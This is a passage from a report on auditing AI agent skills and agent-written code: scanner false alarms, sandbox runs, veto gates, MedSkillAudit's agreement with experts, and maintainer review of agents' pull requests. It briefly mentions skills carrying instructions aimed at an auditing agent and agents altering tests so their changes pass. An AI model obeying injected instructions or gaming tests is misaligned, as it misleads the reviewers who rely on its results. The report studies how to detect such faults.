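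Scanners usually check a skill without the software project it belongs to. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested whether the project could explain why a skill was flagged. They started with 2,887 pairs, each made up of a skill and its GitHub repository, in which both Cisco's scanner and a GPT-5.3 reviewer had flagged the skill. A model then reviewed each skill alongside parts of the repository's description and code. Only 15 pairs, or 0.52%, remained suspicious. The check cost about one cent per pair, or a fifth of a cent when the system reused stored prompts.

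More than 0.52% of the flagged skills could be malicious. A pair remained suspicious only if the repository itself looked suspicious, so a harmful skill in an otherwise respectable project could pass. Two researchers examined 18 of the flagged repositories by hand and judged all of them benign, but with a sample that small, up to about 15% of the rest could still be malicious.

Xiong and Zhang's labels, by contrast, imply that about 39% of their 276 skills deserved a flag. The two results are compatible, because a skill can need human review without coming from a malicious project.

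### False alarms in a scientific library

The asthma skill would probably cause a false alarm, because it reads a key and then connects to a server. *Scientific Agent Skills* (Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports many such alarms in a library of 163 research skills. One skill in the library explains how to query 78 scientific databases, 18 of which require a free key.

A scan of the library in August 2026 produced 988 findings, 34 of them critical. Three rules produced 28 of the critical findings. These rules flag any package that both reads an environment variable (a setting stored on the computer, often used for keys) and makes a network call. Eleven skills had a critical finding, and eight of them openly name a credential-like variable in their header.

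Another 449 findings concerned combinations of skills. One of them listed nearly every skill that reads data as part of a possible chain for passing data along.

Kassis and colleagues wrote and maintain most of the library, so they were judging alarms about their own work. They reviewed an earlier scan, from July, and concluded that none of its 33 critical findings was a real problem, but they had not yet reviewed the August findings. They did confirm and fix one finding of lower severity, about data leaving the computer, so it would be unwise to switch such rules off.

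Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in independent tests. They traced 2,790 findings that led to false alarms, and 36% of these concerned access to credentials or local data. One scanner blocked a telephone skill for sending its key to the service that issued it, which is how the skill logs in. Scanners also mistook examples in documentation for code that would run, and ordinary instructions for attempts to take control of the agent.

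For each credential warning, a reviewer can check who issued the key, which address receives it, and whether the description includes this information. If the asthma skill sends the health authority's key only to the health authority's server, the warning is a false alarm.

### Requiring one flag, a majority or all

A registry with several scanners also has to decide how many flags should block a skill. The table shows the share of skills that each rule would block in three studies.

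| Skills scanned | One flag | Majority | All scanners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67,453 on ClawHub, May 2026, three scanners | 52.8% | 9.6% | 0.7% |
| 61,990 on ClawHub, June 2026, three scanners | 39.0% | not given | 0.7% |
| 27,111 on Skills.sh, five scanners | 31.0% | 2.7% | 0.1% |

Xiong and Zhang didn't test these rules, but their figures put limits on how well each could work. Their rates imply that about 107 of the 276 skills deserved a flag. No scanner flagged about 37 of those, so a one-flag rule would catch the other 70. The three scanners raised about 116 correct flags on those 70 skills, which is 46 more than one per skill. A majority rule would therefore catch between 23 skills, if every skill with a second flag also had a third, and 46, if none did. The same reasoning gives the limits for false alarms.

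| Rule | Skills deserving a flag that it catches | Other skills that it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| One flag | 65% | 31% |
| Two of three flags | 21–43% | 4–8% |
| All three flags | at most 21% | at most 4% |
| Model reviewer alone | 61% | 19% |

Blocking a skill when either the model reviewer or one of the other two scanners flags it would catch only slightly more of the skills that deserve a flag than the model reviewer catches alone, but it would also block many more of the skills that don't. Blocking a skill only when at least two of the three flag it would reduce false alarms but miss more than half of the skills that deserve a flag.

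Majority voting looks even worse for malicious skills. Koc and colleagues' three scanners raised 190 flags on 156 of the 206 skills that ClawHub called malicious. So at most 34 of the 206 had the two flags needed for a majority, and 50 had none. Voting works best when all the scanners check for the same thing, but a malware database and a model reviewer check for different things.

A single flag is a good reason to review a skill, but not to reject it. At ten minutes each, reviewing the 35,600 skills with at least one flag in that study would take almost 6,000 hours. Registries could start with the more serious flags, such as malware detected in a bundled program.

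### Running the skill in a sandbox

Running a skill can show what an agent does with it. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which an agent tries each skill in an isolated sandbox with dummy data. The sandbox blocks dangerous actions and records them, along with file changes and network activity. A model then evaluates this record together with a rule matcher's findings.

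In a test on 80 malicious and 60 benign skills, the combined system caught 85% of the malicious skills and flagged 5 benign ones. Cisco's scanner caught 91% but flagged 33 benign skills. With a small model added, it caught 85% and flagged 40 benign skills. The scanner's false-alarm rate in this test is much higher than Yang and colleagues measured. They counted only serious findings, so a different cut-off may explain part of the gap.

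Most of the improvement seems to come from running the skill. A model that read only the skill's contents had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.70. Adding the sandbox record raised the score to 0.85, and then adding the rule findings raised it to 0.89. A single run can still miss behaviour that appears only in other circumstances.

### Comparing an agent with and without the skill

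A safe skill may still be useless. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (Kevin, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) describes ACES, an NVIDIA system that measures whether a skill helps.

1. The skill's author writes test questions, each with a reference answer and a list of expected behaviours. Some questions name the skill, some only describe a task it should handle, and some are unrelated, to check that the agent leaves the skill alone.
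2. An agent answers each question in a fresh environment, once with the skill and once without it. Any other installed skills stay the same.
3. ACES scores both runs from 0 to 1 on six measures and averages the differences. The result is called *skill lift*.

For the asthma skill, a test question might be "Which five districts had the most admissions in 2025?", with no mention of the skill. Fixed rules check whether the agent opened SKILL.md before running the script, whether it wasted steps, and whether it did anything unsafe. A model judges whether the answer is accurate, whether the agent achieved the goal, and whether it behaved as expected. These runs would also expose a skill that is described as having functions it doesn't contain, like the one in MedSkillAudit.

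Kevin and colleagues report 947 paired comparisons covering 58 skills and four agent programs. The average score was 0.533 without the skill and 0.746 with it, a lift of 0.213. That lift somewhat overstates the benefit, because one of the six measures gives credit for opening the skill, which the agent can't do without it. On accuracy and goal achievement alone, the lift was 0.180.

The skill improved the overall score in 689 comparisons, made no difference in 171 and lowered it in 87. In some of the 87, the agent found the skill but cut its answer short or skipped a check. Others were due to technical failures. *SkillEval* (2026) likewise warns that a failed run may be caused by the model, a tool or the set-up, so a reviewer should read the run's record before blaming the skill.

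The average lift ranged from 0.09 with the agent program Terminus-2 to 0.36 with OpenCode. It also shrank when a stronger model could do more of the work without the skill. A useful skill may therefore add little after a model upgrade.

Across 62 skills, each type of score from scans of a skill's structure and writing had close to zero correlation with how much the skill helped, though with so few skills a weak relationship is still possible.

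A good live result also cannot replace a security check. In one trial, a skill for sharing an agent's transcripts left a dummy access key in an intermediate file. The agent removed the key only from the final file, and its answer got full marks for accuracy. Only a check of the intermediate files found the key.

The evidence for ACES comes from its developers at NVIDIA, who haven't yet measured how often the model that judges the runs agrees with people. The results also depend on how well the author's questions represent real use.

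Running the same tasks with and without a skill avoids a misleading comparison. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026) cites a study in which agents did better on tasks where they loaded a skill than on tasks where they skipped it. But when the researchers compared runs of the same tasks, the skill made the results worse. Both results could occur if agents load a skill mainly for easier tasks.

*MedSkill-E²* (2026) compares an agent left to use a skill unaided with one that gets help using it, to measure how much benefit is lost because agents underuse skills. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) also compares different skills on the same task, which is closer to the choice a user faces in a public registry.

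Live comparisons take far longer than scans. The number of runs is 2 × skills × agents × questions × attempts, so testing the asthma skill with three agents, eight questions and three attempts would take 144 runs. In a separate experiment, Kevin and colleagues measured averages of 258 seconds with one skill installed and 451 seconds with 20. If those are times per run, the 144 runs would take about 10 hours with one skill and 18 hours with 20, unless some ran in parallel. Kevin and colleagues don't report a cost in dollars. They recommend scanning a skill after every change, and saving live comparisons for release candidates, high-risk skills and cases where a reviewer asks for one.

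## Combining the checks into a release decision

An audit of the asthma skill might find safe packages, a vague description and one citation that nobody can locate. If the release decision depends on a total score, good results can make up for bad ones. That is reasonable for the vague description but not for an invented citation, because good documentation elsewhere doesn't make the citation real.

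### Why some failures need a veto

Averaging hides serious failures. If an auditor scores five of the skill's answers out of 100 and takes 30 points off one for an invented citation, the average falls by only six points.

Bousetouane (2026), in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, combines an agent's four scores using a geometric mean, the fourth root of their product, so a low score reduces the total more than it would in an ordinary average. With scores of 95, 95, 95 and 20, the ordinary average is 76 and the geometric mean is 64. High scores still offset part of the low one, so Bousetouane also caps the total just below the release threshold after a critical safety failure. Bousetouane is affiliated with ProofAgent.ai, which makes the tool that uses this scoring method.

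A final report can also contradict the checks behind it. *Beyond Object Validation* (Liu, 2026) describes a release from DRSS, a system that produces research reports. The release's results supported 60 points and its certificate recorded a failure, but the report showed 100 points and a "Gold Path". Every automated check had passed because none compared the report with the certificate. Another DRSS package also received 100 points, despite having four gaps and no completed dossiers. Liu proposes a two-part rule to prevent this.

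```
accept = every gate passes AND quality score >= threshold
```

A separate program then recomputes the decision from the saved results. If any file changes after the checks, the release process starts again from the beginning. Liu studied systems from the same research programme that produced these rules, and has not yet tested whether the rules catch more faults than existing checks.

A veto also lets a single false alarm block a sound artifact. If each of eight independent checks has a veto and wrongly fails 3% of sound artifacts, the audit will reject about 22% of them. A failure should therefore cause automatic rejection only if it is serious and the check is rarely wrong. Scanner warnings about credentials are serious but often wrong, so a person should confirm them before the audit rejects the artifact.

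A missing name or description in a skill's header is a good reason for a veto, because a fixed rule detects it reliably and agents need both fields to find the skill. A model reviewer may overlook the importance of a missing field. In the NVIDIA system that Kevin and colleagues describe, a skill must score at least 70 out of 100 on a rule-based structural check, and a model then judges its clarity. The model can give a high score to a skill with an incomplete header if the rest is excellent.

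The choice of threshold can matter more than the scoring. *AgentStripes* (2026) rates AI agents using a score and several gates, and its developers set the gate thresholds by judgement. The safety gate determined the level of 20 repositories. Lowering its threshold by one point altered 13 final ratings, and a similar change to another gate altered nine.

An audit also needs a rule for checks that produce no result. Bousetouane's rule blocks the release until someone supplies the missing evidence. The evidence may be easy to find. In *AgentStripes*, model judges left 22 gate ratings blank because they had not received the relevant files, but the release contained those files in every case.

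### How MedSkillAudit reaches a verdict

MedSkillAudit combines eight veto gates with a score. The company AIPOCH developed it with the pathology department of a Fudan University hospital. Hou and colleagues described it in April 2026, and AIPOCH's *Skill Auditor* gives the full instructions.

| Gate | What fails it |
|---|---|
| Operational stability | More than 20% of runs fail, the skill crashes at random or loops forever, or its dependencies conflict |
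| Structural consistency | The header lacks a name or description, or the output format is inconsistent |
| Result determinism | Results vary substantially on the same input, or random numbers have no seed |
| System security | The skill runs a user's text as code, or lets outside text take control of the agent |
| Scientific integrity | An output contains invented citations, sample sizes, p-values or trial results |
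| Practice boundaries | An output diagnoses a patient or omits a required medical disclaimer |
| Methodological baseline | An output contains a basic fallacy, such as treating a correlation as a cause |
| Code usability | The skill generates code that can't run |

The first four gates are structural, and failing any of them ends the audit at once. The other four are research gates, which the auditor applies after testing the skill. They apply to skills for finding evidence, designing studies, analysing data and academic writing, but not to those in a fifth category, "other".

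A skill that passes the structural gates gets a *static score* based on its instructions and code. The auditor awards up to four points for each of 25 criteria.

| Area | Criteria | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Completeness, correctness, appropriateness | 12 |
| Reliability | Fault tolerance, error reporting, recoverability | 12 |
| Performance | Token cost, execution efficiency | 8 |
| Use by agents | Learnability, consistency, feedback, error prevention | 16 |
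| Use by people | Discoverability, forgiveness | 8 |
| Security | Credential safety, input validation, data safety | 12 |
| Maintenance | Modularity, modifiability, testability | 12 |
| Agent-specific design | Trigger precision, staged loading, composability, safe repetition, ways to stop | 20 |

Security needs a gate as well as points, because a skill with no points for security can still score high enough for public release. With full marks for everything else, its static score would be 88, and if its test outputs averaged 90, its final score would be 89.2.

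The auditor then writes three, five or seven test inputs, depending on the skill's complexity. Every skill gets two ordinary requests and one edge case. More complex skills also get a third ordinary request and a complicated one. The most complex skills get those five plus a request slightly outside the skill's purpose and an ambiguous or hostile one.

Each output can earn up to 40 points for general quality and up to 60 for qualities specific to its category, such as whether analysis code runs. The average score across all outputs is the *dynamic score*. The auditor also writes three to five yes-or-no statements about each output, such as "includes the required disclaimer". These don't affect the score, but if a safety or scope statement fails on two or more outputs, the skill is a candidate for rejection.

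```
final score = 0.4 × static score + 0.6 × mean dynamic score
```

| Final score | Disposition | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|
| 85 or more | Production Ready | Public release |
| 75–84 | Limited Release | Restricted or monitored release |
| 60–74 | Beta Only | Internal use |
| Below 60, or any veto | Reject | None |

If the asthma skill has a static score of 90 and a mean dynamic score of 80, its final score is 36 + 48 = 84, and it gets a limited release. With a mean dynamic score of 82, the total is 36 + 49.2 = 85.2, and the skill is production ready. If there are five test inputs, ten more points on a single output would raise the mean from 80 to 82. An invented citation in any output would disqualify the skill, even if both scores were 100.

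The weights also affect the release decision. If the two scores counted equally, 90 and 80 would average 85, and the skill would be production ready without any improvement. Hou and colleagues give more weight to the dynamic score because running a skill exposes faults that reading it can miss, such as a call to a function that the installed library doesn't have. In three of the five categories, the dynamic score also tracked expert opinion more closely than the static score did. They report no tests of other weights or thresholds.

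### Gaps in the procedure

The stability gate depends on how often the skill fails when it runs, but the auditor applies the gate before testing. At that stage, the instructions mention only reading the files. Checking stability again after testing would be safer.

A few test inputs can also miss an occasional failure. A skill that invents a citation in one answer out of five has about a 51% chance of inventing none across three inputs, and a 21% chance across seven. Only the most complex skills get a hostile request, so a short skill with a harmful instruction would be tested on just three friendly requests.

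The instructions for skills that call an outside service are more worrying. An auditor without credentials for the service is told to note this and "simulate the expected output based on documentation". The dynamic score then depends partly on output the skill never produced, even though the audit rejects skills for invented data. Bousetouane's rule of blocking release until the evidence exists is better.

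Claude writes the test inputs, runs the skill and scores the result. If a skill has no scripts, Claude also produces the output by following the instructions, so the dynamic score partly measures Claude. Hou and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to give the static score more weight for such skills.

The auditor is itself an agent skill, so it can be a security risk. Socket, a software security company, labelled it suspicious in an April scan (*skill-auditor*, 2026) because it reads untrusted skills, may run their scripts and writes modified files. Socket found no clear malicious intent. A skill under audit could contain instructions aimed at the auditor, so the audit should run in an isolated container without real credentials.

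The published version also ends by rewriting the skill, even after a veto. The rewritten skill is a new artifact and needs its own audit.

### The study of 75 skills

Hou and colleagues took 15 skills from each category, drawn from four rounds of development by two teams. Two experts tried each skill and gave it a score, a disposition and a yes-or-no flag for high risk. The consensus score was the average of their scores. If their dispositions were one step apart, the consensus disposition was the one closer to the average score, and if they were further apart, it was the more cautious one.

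The experts' consensus was Production Ready for 17 skills, Limited Release for 15, Beta Only for 31 and Reject for 12, so 43 of the 75 skills (57.3%) fell below Limited Release. These are the experts' ratings, not MedSkillAudit's. Because the sample included early drafts, we can't use it to estimate how many published skills are unfit for release.

The lowest score, 40.0, went to a skill for forecasting research funding, which returned mock data as if they were real results from an online service. Another funding skill contained made-up data that its SKILL.md did not disclose. A third skill, for finding biological functions that are unusually common in a list of genes, had code that called the wrong functions and a species mismatch in its gene annotation. Looking up mouse genes in human records, for example, could give a convincing but wrong list of biological functions. Other rejected skills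 had dependencies that would not install or results that changed between runs.

Seven of the 12 rejected skills failed a veto gate, and the other five scored too low. The experts had disagreed about what to do with each of the 12.

The code-usability gate caught six skills whose documentation looked complete but whose generated code didn't work. Only three of the 12 rejected skills are listed as failing this gate, so the experts seem to have judged the other three more favorably. If that code really didn't run, the gate was right and the experts were too lenient. But gates also rejected some skills that the experts rated highly, and the system's score was up to 42.7 points below the consensus.

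### How to measure agreement

The *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC) measures how much scores depend on the thing being scored rather than on other factors, such as who scored it. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) gives the general formula as the variance of interest divided by the total variance.

```
ICC = variance between skills / (variance between skills + unwanted variance)
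```

Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, give an example with six measurements of how far part of the spine bends. The patients' true values have a variance of 9.6 and the measurement errors have a variance of 12.8, so the ICC is 9.6 / 22.4 = 0.43. When the ICC is below 0.5, the error variance is larger than the variance of the true values. Koo and Li call reliability poor below 0.5, moderate from 0.5 to 0.75, good from 0.75 to 0.9, and excellent above 0.9. They advise readers to apply these labels to the whole 95% confidence interval.

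*Cohen's kappa* measures agreement on categories, such as dispositions, after allowing for chance.

```
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

Suppose two reviewers each approve 90 of 100 skills. If they chose at random at those rates, they would agree on about 82. If they actually agree on 90, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. A kappa of zero means they agree no more often than expected by chance, and a negative value means they agree less often.

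*Weighted kappa* gives partial credit for near misses. With four dispositions and the linear weights that Hou and colleagues used, a match gets full credit, a one-step difference gets two-thirds, a two-step difference gets one-third, and a three-step difference gets none.

The table compares MedSkillAudit's agreement with the consensus and the two experts' agreement with each other.

| Measure | System and consensus | Expert and expert |
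|---|---|---|
| ICC (95% interval) | 0.449 (0.250–0.610) | 0.300 (0.080–0.490) |
| Weighted kappa | 0.215 | 0.270 |
| Same disposition | 29.3% | 37.3% |
| Same or one step apart | 82.7% | 74.7% |

By Koo and Li's standard, the experts' agreement was poor and the system's was poor to moderate. The system's percentages in the last two rows are lower than someone could get by giving every skill the same rating without looking at it. Rating every skill Beta Only would have matched the consensus 41.3% of the time, and rating every skill Limited Release would have come within one step of it 84.0% of the time. Weighted kappa would be zero for both rules, however, so the system does seem to pick up some real differences between skills.

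### Whether the system beats a human reviewer

The system's ICC of 0.449 measures its agreement with the average of two experts' scores, while the "human baseline" of 0.300 measures agreement between one expert and another. Hou and colleagues emphasise that the system's figure is higher, but averaging cancels some individual errors, so almost any competent reviewer will agree better with the average than with a single expert.

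To estimate the size of this advantage, suppose a third expert is as reliable as the first two, and none of the three is consistently harsher than the others. If *r* is the ICC between two experts, the third expert's expected ICC with the average of the other two is as follows.

```
2r / (1 + (1 + r)/2) = 0.60 / 1.65 = 0.36,   for r = 0.300
```

So averaging alone could account for over 40% of the gap between 0.300 and 0.449. The rest could be chance, because the system's interval includes both 0.300 and 0.36 and overlaps most of the experts' interval. Overlapping intervals don't prove that two values are equal, but Hou and colleagues report no direct test of the difference. On the disposition, the system had a lower weighted kappa and fewer exact matches than the experts.

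Disagreement between experts can also make a model look good. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) studied a task in which five people judged whether one sentence follows from another. Claude 3 Sonnet agreed with the majority slightly more than the people agreed with each other (0.72 against 0.70 on a measure that adjusts for chance). On the most disputed items, its advantage was large (0.37 against 0.04). But when all five people gave the same answer, their agreement was 1.00 by definition, and the model reached only 0.83.

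Even random labels can appear to beat people on disputed items. When two people choose different labels, a third label chosen at random can't agree with them less than they agree with each other, and it may match one of them. In Hou and colleagues' study, the experts' disagreements required adjudication on 64% of the skills. A better test would compare the system with the experts on the skills where the experts agreed.

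The abstract also compares a "score divergence" of 9.5 for the system with 12.4 for the experts. These are standard deviations of the absolute differences, so they measure how much the gaps varied, not how large they were. The experts' scores differed by 13.8 points on average. The other published figures imply an average gap of about 11 points between the system and the consensus, but averaging the experts' scores favors the system in this comparison too.

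For an individual skill, the gap can be much larger. About 95% of the system's scores should fall between 29.0 points below the consensus and 26.2 points above it, so a score of 84 for the asthma skill is compatible with an expert score anywhere from 58 to 100. That range covers all four dispositions, and the difference between 84 and 85.2 means very little beside it.

The experts used the same scoring dimensions as the system, so both could miss something important that those dimensions leave out and still agree. The experts also had no practice session to settle how to apply the scale, which probably lowered their agreement with each other and made the baseline easier to beat.

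Two people served as "Expert 1", one for the first 45 skills and the other for the remaining 30. Koo and Li recommend a different form of ICC when raters change between subjects, and at least three raters where possible. The study also reports no repeated audits of the same skill, so it doesn't show how often MedSkillAudit would give the same result twice.

The developers have an interest in the result. AIPOCH offers a library of more than 550 skills, *Medical Research Agent Skills*, and states that it reviews every one with MedSkillAudit. Its chief executive, Huimei Wang, is also a corresponding author of the study. In a June press release, AIPOCH (2026) said that the evaluations "aligned closely with expert reviewers" and gave consistent results across assessments. An ICC of 0.449 doesn't support the claim of close alignment, and the results by category contradict the claim of consistency.

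Reviewers tend to agree more on narrower questions. In *Skill-Use* (2026), people marked whether an agent's run had satisfied specific requirements, and pairs of annotators agreed on 86 of 100 items, with a kappa of 0.65. That was a different task, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but they are some reason to ask reviewers whether a particular citation exists before asking them to rate a whole skill out of 100.

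### Where the scoring rules failed

The system's agreement with the experts varied widely by category.

| Category (15 skills each) | ICC with consensus (95% interval) | System's average difference from consensus | Skills needing adjudication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence insight | 0.551 (0.060 to 0.820) | −1.5 | 9 |
| Data analysis | 0.506 (−0.010 to 0.800) | +1.1 | 10 |
| Other | 0.353 (−0.170 to 0.720) | −3.5 | 13 |
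| Protocol design | 0.232 (−0.210 to 0.630) | −6.1 | 1 |
| Academic writing | −0.567 (−0.890 to −0.040) | +3.1 | 15 |

The study's abstract wrongly gives protocol design the highest ICC, 0.551, which belongs to evidence insight. Protocol design's actual ICC, 0.232, may make the system look worse than it was. Consensus scores in that category ranged only from 80.0 to 90.7, and when skills score so similarly, even modest disagreements produce a low ICC.

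In academic writing, the system tended to give lower scores to skills that the experts rated higher. One of its rules treated orderly paragraphs and standard scientific caution, such as "these results suggest", as signs of AI writing, but the experts considered both good academic style. Another rule took points off long outputs, though a full manuscript section has to be long.

Hou and colleagues interpret the negative result as useful. They argue that the experts may have judged a skill by its best output, while the system tested it on varied inputs and found problems that the experts missed. This is possible, but they didn't test it, and the scoring rules are a simpler explanation. The experts also disagreed about all 15 writing skills, so their consensus is a weak standard here. Until a corrected version of the system has been tested, its score shouldn't determine whether a writing skill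 is released.

The developers found another problem when they audited a skill for comparing gene activity. The fault-tolerance criterion took points off code for stopping on bad input. But if a sample has a malformed identifier, stopping is the right response, because continuing could assign its data to the wrong group. Similarly, if the asthma skill encounters a hospital row with no district, it should report the row and stop instead of guessing where the patients live.

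Two related criteria caused similar problems. "Forgiveness" rewarded code for correcting unclear input automatically, which can change the result of a statistical analysis without warning. "Recoverability" rewarded error messages written for people, but an agent needs a structured error code it can act on. All three criteria suit ordinary software that a person uses directly.

Version 1.1.0 changes these rules for data analysis and protocol design, and adds a note for some skills in the "other" category. Nobody has yet tested it in a controlled study. Hou and colleagues expect it to correct the low scores in protocol design, but they also attribute those scores to the stability gate, which rejected some instruction-only skills that the experts liked. The three criteria are worth 12 static points, or at most 4.8 points of the final score, so they can't explain the whole 6.1-point difference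 through the static score. If the gate caused most of the difference, changing the criteria won't be enough to correct the scores.

### A checklist for a general audit

The table extends the same approach to all the artifacts discussed so far. "Veto" means the auditor withholds the artifact until someone fixes the fault. "Veto if confirmed" means a person first reviews the finding, because the check raises too many false alarms or requires judgement. "Score" means the fault lowers the score but doesn't block release by itself. The auditor should set all limits before the first run. A required check that can't run should block release until it can.

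| Check | What the auditor runs | What counts as failure | Veto or score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan and data selection | A comparison of the request with the files, definitions and filters used | The wrong data, or the wrong part of the data | Veto if confirmed |
| Code validity | A parser and a search for undefined names | Code that can't be parsed, or an undefined name that stops a required function | Veto |
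| Code security | Data tracing and a search for exposed keys | Untrusted input reaches a dangerous call, or the code contains a live key | Veto if confirmed |
| Code quality | A static analyser | Duplicated code, overlong functions and similar flaws | Score |
| Correct behaviour | Existing tests, plus new ones that the agent hasn't seen | A wrong answer to a request that the artifact should handle | Veto if confirmed |
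| Clean-environment run | Installation from the manifest in a fresh container, then every documented command | Installation or a documented command fails | Veto |
| Automatic repairs | A comparison of the repaired files with the originals | A fake package, or a test changed so that it passes | Veto if confirmed |
| Package existence | A registry lookup of every package in manifests, scripts and written instructions | A package that doesn't exist | Veto |
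| Package trust | A check of each package's age, owner, release history and purpose | A suspicious package, or one that the code wasn't written for | Veto if confirmed |
| Known vulnerabilities | A database lookup of every installed version | A serious vulnerability that affects this use | Veto if confirmed |
| Licences | A comparison of package licences and copied code with the intended use | Terms that forbid the intended use | Veto if confirmed |
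| Unneeded packages | A trace of every documented command, then a run without the suspect packages | Packages that the artifact doesn't need | Score |
| Reproducibility | Two complete runs, with the outputs compared | A difference larger than the limit | Veto on the affected outputs |
| Numbers and totals | A recalculation from the saved results | A reported number that doesn't match its source | Veto on the affected outputs |
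| Citations | A database lookup, then a reading of the relevant passage | An invented source, or one that doesn't support the claim | Veto if confirmed |
| Data authenticity | A comparison with a fresh copy, and a search for data written into the code | Invented or altered data presented as real | Veto if confirmed |
| Methods and conclusions | An expert review of the analysis and the log of all runs | An unsuitable method, or a conclusion that doesn't follow | Veto if confirmed |
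| Skill safety | Scanners and a run in a sandbox | Malware, or data sent somewhere without the user's agreement | Veto if confirmed |
| Skill usefulness | The same tasks with and without the skill | No improvement in the results | Score |
| Documentation | A reading of the instructions by someone new to the artifact | Unclear steps, or no guidance on when to use it | Score |
| Release record | A separate recalculation of the decision, and checksums of all files | The announced decision is wrong, or a file has changed since the audit | Veto |

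## What expert reviewers still decide

For 11 of the 21 checks in the general audit, a person must confirm a fault before it blocks a release. Reviewers have limited time and make mistakes, so the people who design an audit must choose carefully which decisions to give them.

### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

Maintainers, the people who run an open-source project, decide which proposed changes go into it. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared maintainers' decisions with test results. Four maintainers reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written to fix issues from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark in the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. The main comparison used only changes that had passed the benchmark's tests.

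The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged into their code. METR did not tell them which changes came from people and which came from models. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR adjusted the models' results by dividing their acceptance rates by 68%. For example, if a model passes the tests on 70% of the issues and maintainers accept its changes on 34%, its adjusted acceptance rate is 50%, which is 20 points below its test score.

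The actual gap averaged about 35 points before the adjustment and 24 points after it. Even with the adjustment, METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests. The tests seldom seemed too strict. When maintainers reviewed a small, non-random set of failed changes, they found a valid one for only one of 27 issues.

The maintainers rejected some changes mainly because they didn't fix the issue, had bugs or broke other code. They rejected others that worked but were too verbose or ignored the project's standards. Claude Opus 4 failed the tests less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted its work only slightly more often, because many of the additional changes that passed had poor code quality. Better tests would catch some of the bugs, but tests of behaviour don't measure how easy the code will be to maintain.

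The models had only one attempt at each change, whereas a human developer normally revises it after feedback. METR therefore doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do. The maintainers also worked without the projects' usual automated checks, and METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models. The maintainers may have recognised some of the human changes from the projects' history, which would have raised the 68% baseline and made the adjusted gap look too large.

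The newest models in the experiment were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, both from 2025, so the 24-point gap may not apply to the models of late 2026. METR's data don't show clearly whether the gap is growing or shrinking. It seemed to grow by about 10 points a year across all five models, but by only 4 points, with a standard error of 12, when METR counted only models that led the field at release.

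### Why projects turn down agents' changes

Studies of ordinary pull requests cover many more projects than METR's experiment, but projects often reject pull requests for reasons unrelated to the code. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents. Projects merged 71% of them, including 84% of those for documentation, 64% for bug fixes and 55% for performance improvements.

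The researchers then took 600 of the rejected requests and looked for the main reason for each rejection. The table shows 562 of them, because the other 38 were no longer accessible.

| Main reason | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| No meaningful human review | 228 |
| Duplicate of other work | 142 |
| Failed build or tests | 99 |
| Unwanted feature | 24 |
| Incorrect implementation | 19 |
| Incomplete implementation | 15 |
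| Only setup or test changes | 13 |
| Agent didn't follow the reviewer's instructions | 9 |
| Wrong description or wrong branch | 9 |
| Licence or ownership concerns | 4 |

Only 133 of the 562 requests (24%) had failed builds or tests, or incorrect or incomplete code. A duplicate may be correct. In one case, the maintainers closed a request because another one combined all the related changes. An unwanted feature may also work well, and the quality of an abandoned request is unknown because nobody judged it.

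Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) got a similar result in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* for projects with at least 500 GitHub stars. Of 353 rejected requests, 36% had a clear failure by the agent, 31% had a workflow reason such as duplication or inactivity, and 33% had no visible reason. The two studies aren't independent, because they drew on the same collection of pull requests.

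For the same reason, merge rates are a poor way to compare agents. In Ehsani and colleagues' data, projects merged 83% of Codex's pull requests and 54% of Devin's. But in Peralta and colleagues' sample, clear failures accounted for 48% of Codex's rejected pull requests and 24% of Devin's. Part of the difference in merge rates probably comes from differences between the projects that use each agent.

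A merge doesn't show that anyone reviewed the code closely. Before drawing their sample, Peralta and colleagues set aside 1,249 of 11,048 closed requests because no person had commented on them. Projects had merged 595 of those, about one in 11 of all merged requests, though someone may have read and approved them without commenting.

Peralta and colleagues inspected 364 merged pull requests and found no sign in 288 that a reviewer had requested or made changes. In 28, the agent revised its work after feedback, and in another 28 a reviewer added corrections directly. These corrections mostly concerned missing tests, build settings and project conventions. The remaining 20 were unclear. AI reviewers don't make up for this, since Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found an AI review on fewer than 9% of 2.83 million agent-written requests (*AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, 2026).

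A team that wants to test its audit on past decisions therefore can't assume that merged code was sound and rejected code was defective. It should first remove duplicates, unwanted features and abandoned requests from the rejected group, then have someone check a sample of the merged code.

### What evidence reviewers ask for

In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries. Each answered the same questions about code written mainly by people and code written mainly by AI.

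| Reviewer's usual answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| **What is enough to approve a change?** | | |
| Working through the critical cases personally | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Tests that cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| An explanation of the change | 15.9% | 8.8% |
| **What if part of it can't be verified in time?** | | |
| Block it until someone resolves the doubt | 19.4% | 43.9% |
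| Ask for specific evidence | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| Approve it and record the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |

Reviewers put less weight on tests for AI-written code partly because an AI may have written the tests too. Among the 158 respondents who explained why AI-written code was harder to approve, the most common reason was that it missed the project's context or the constraints of its field. The bug in `top_districts` is easy to miss for the same reason.

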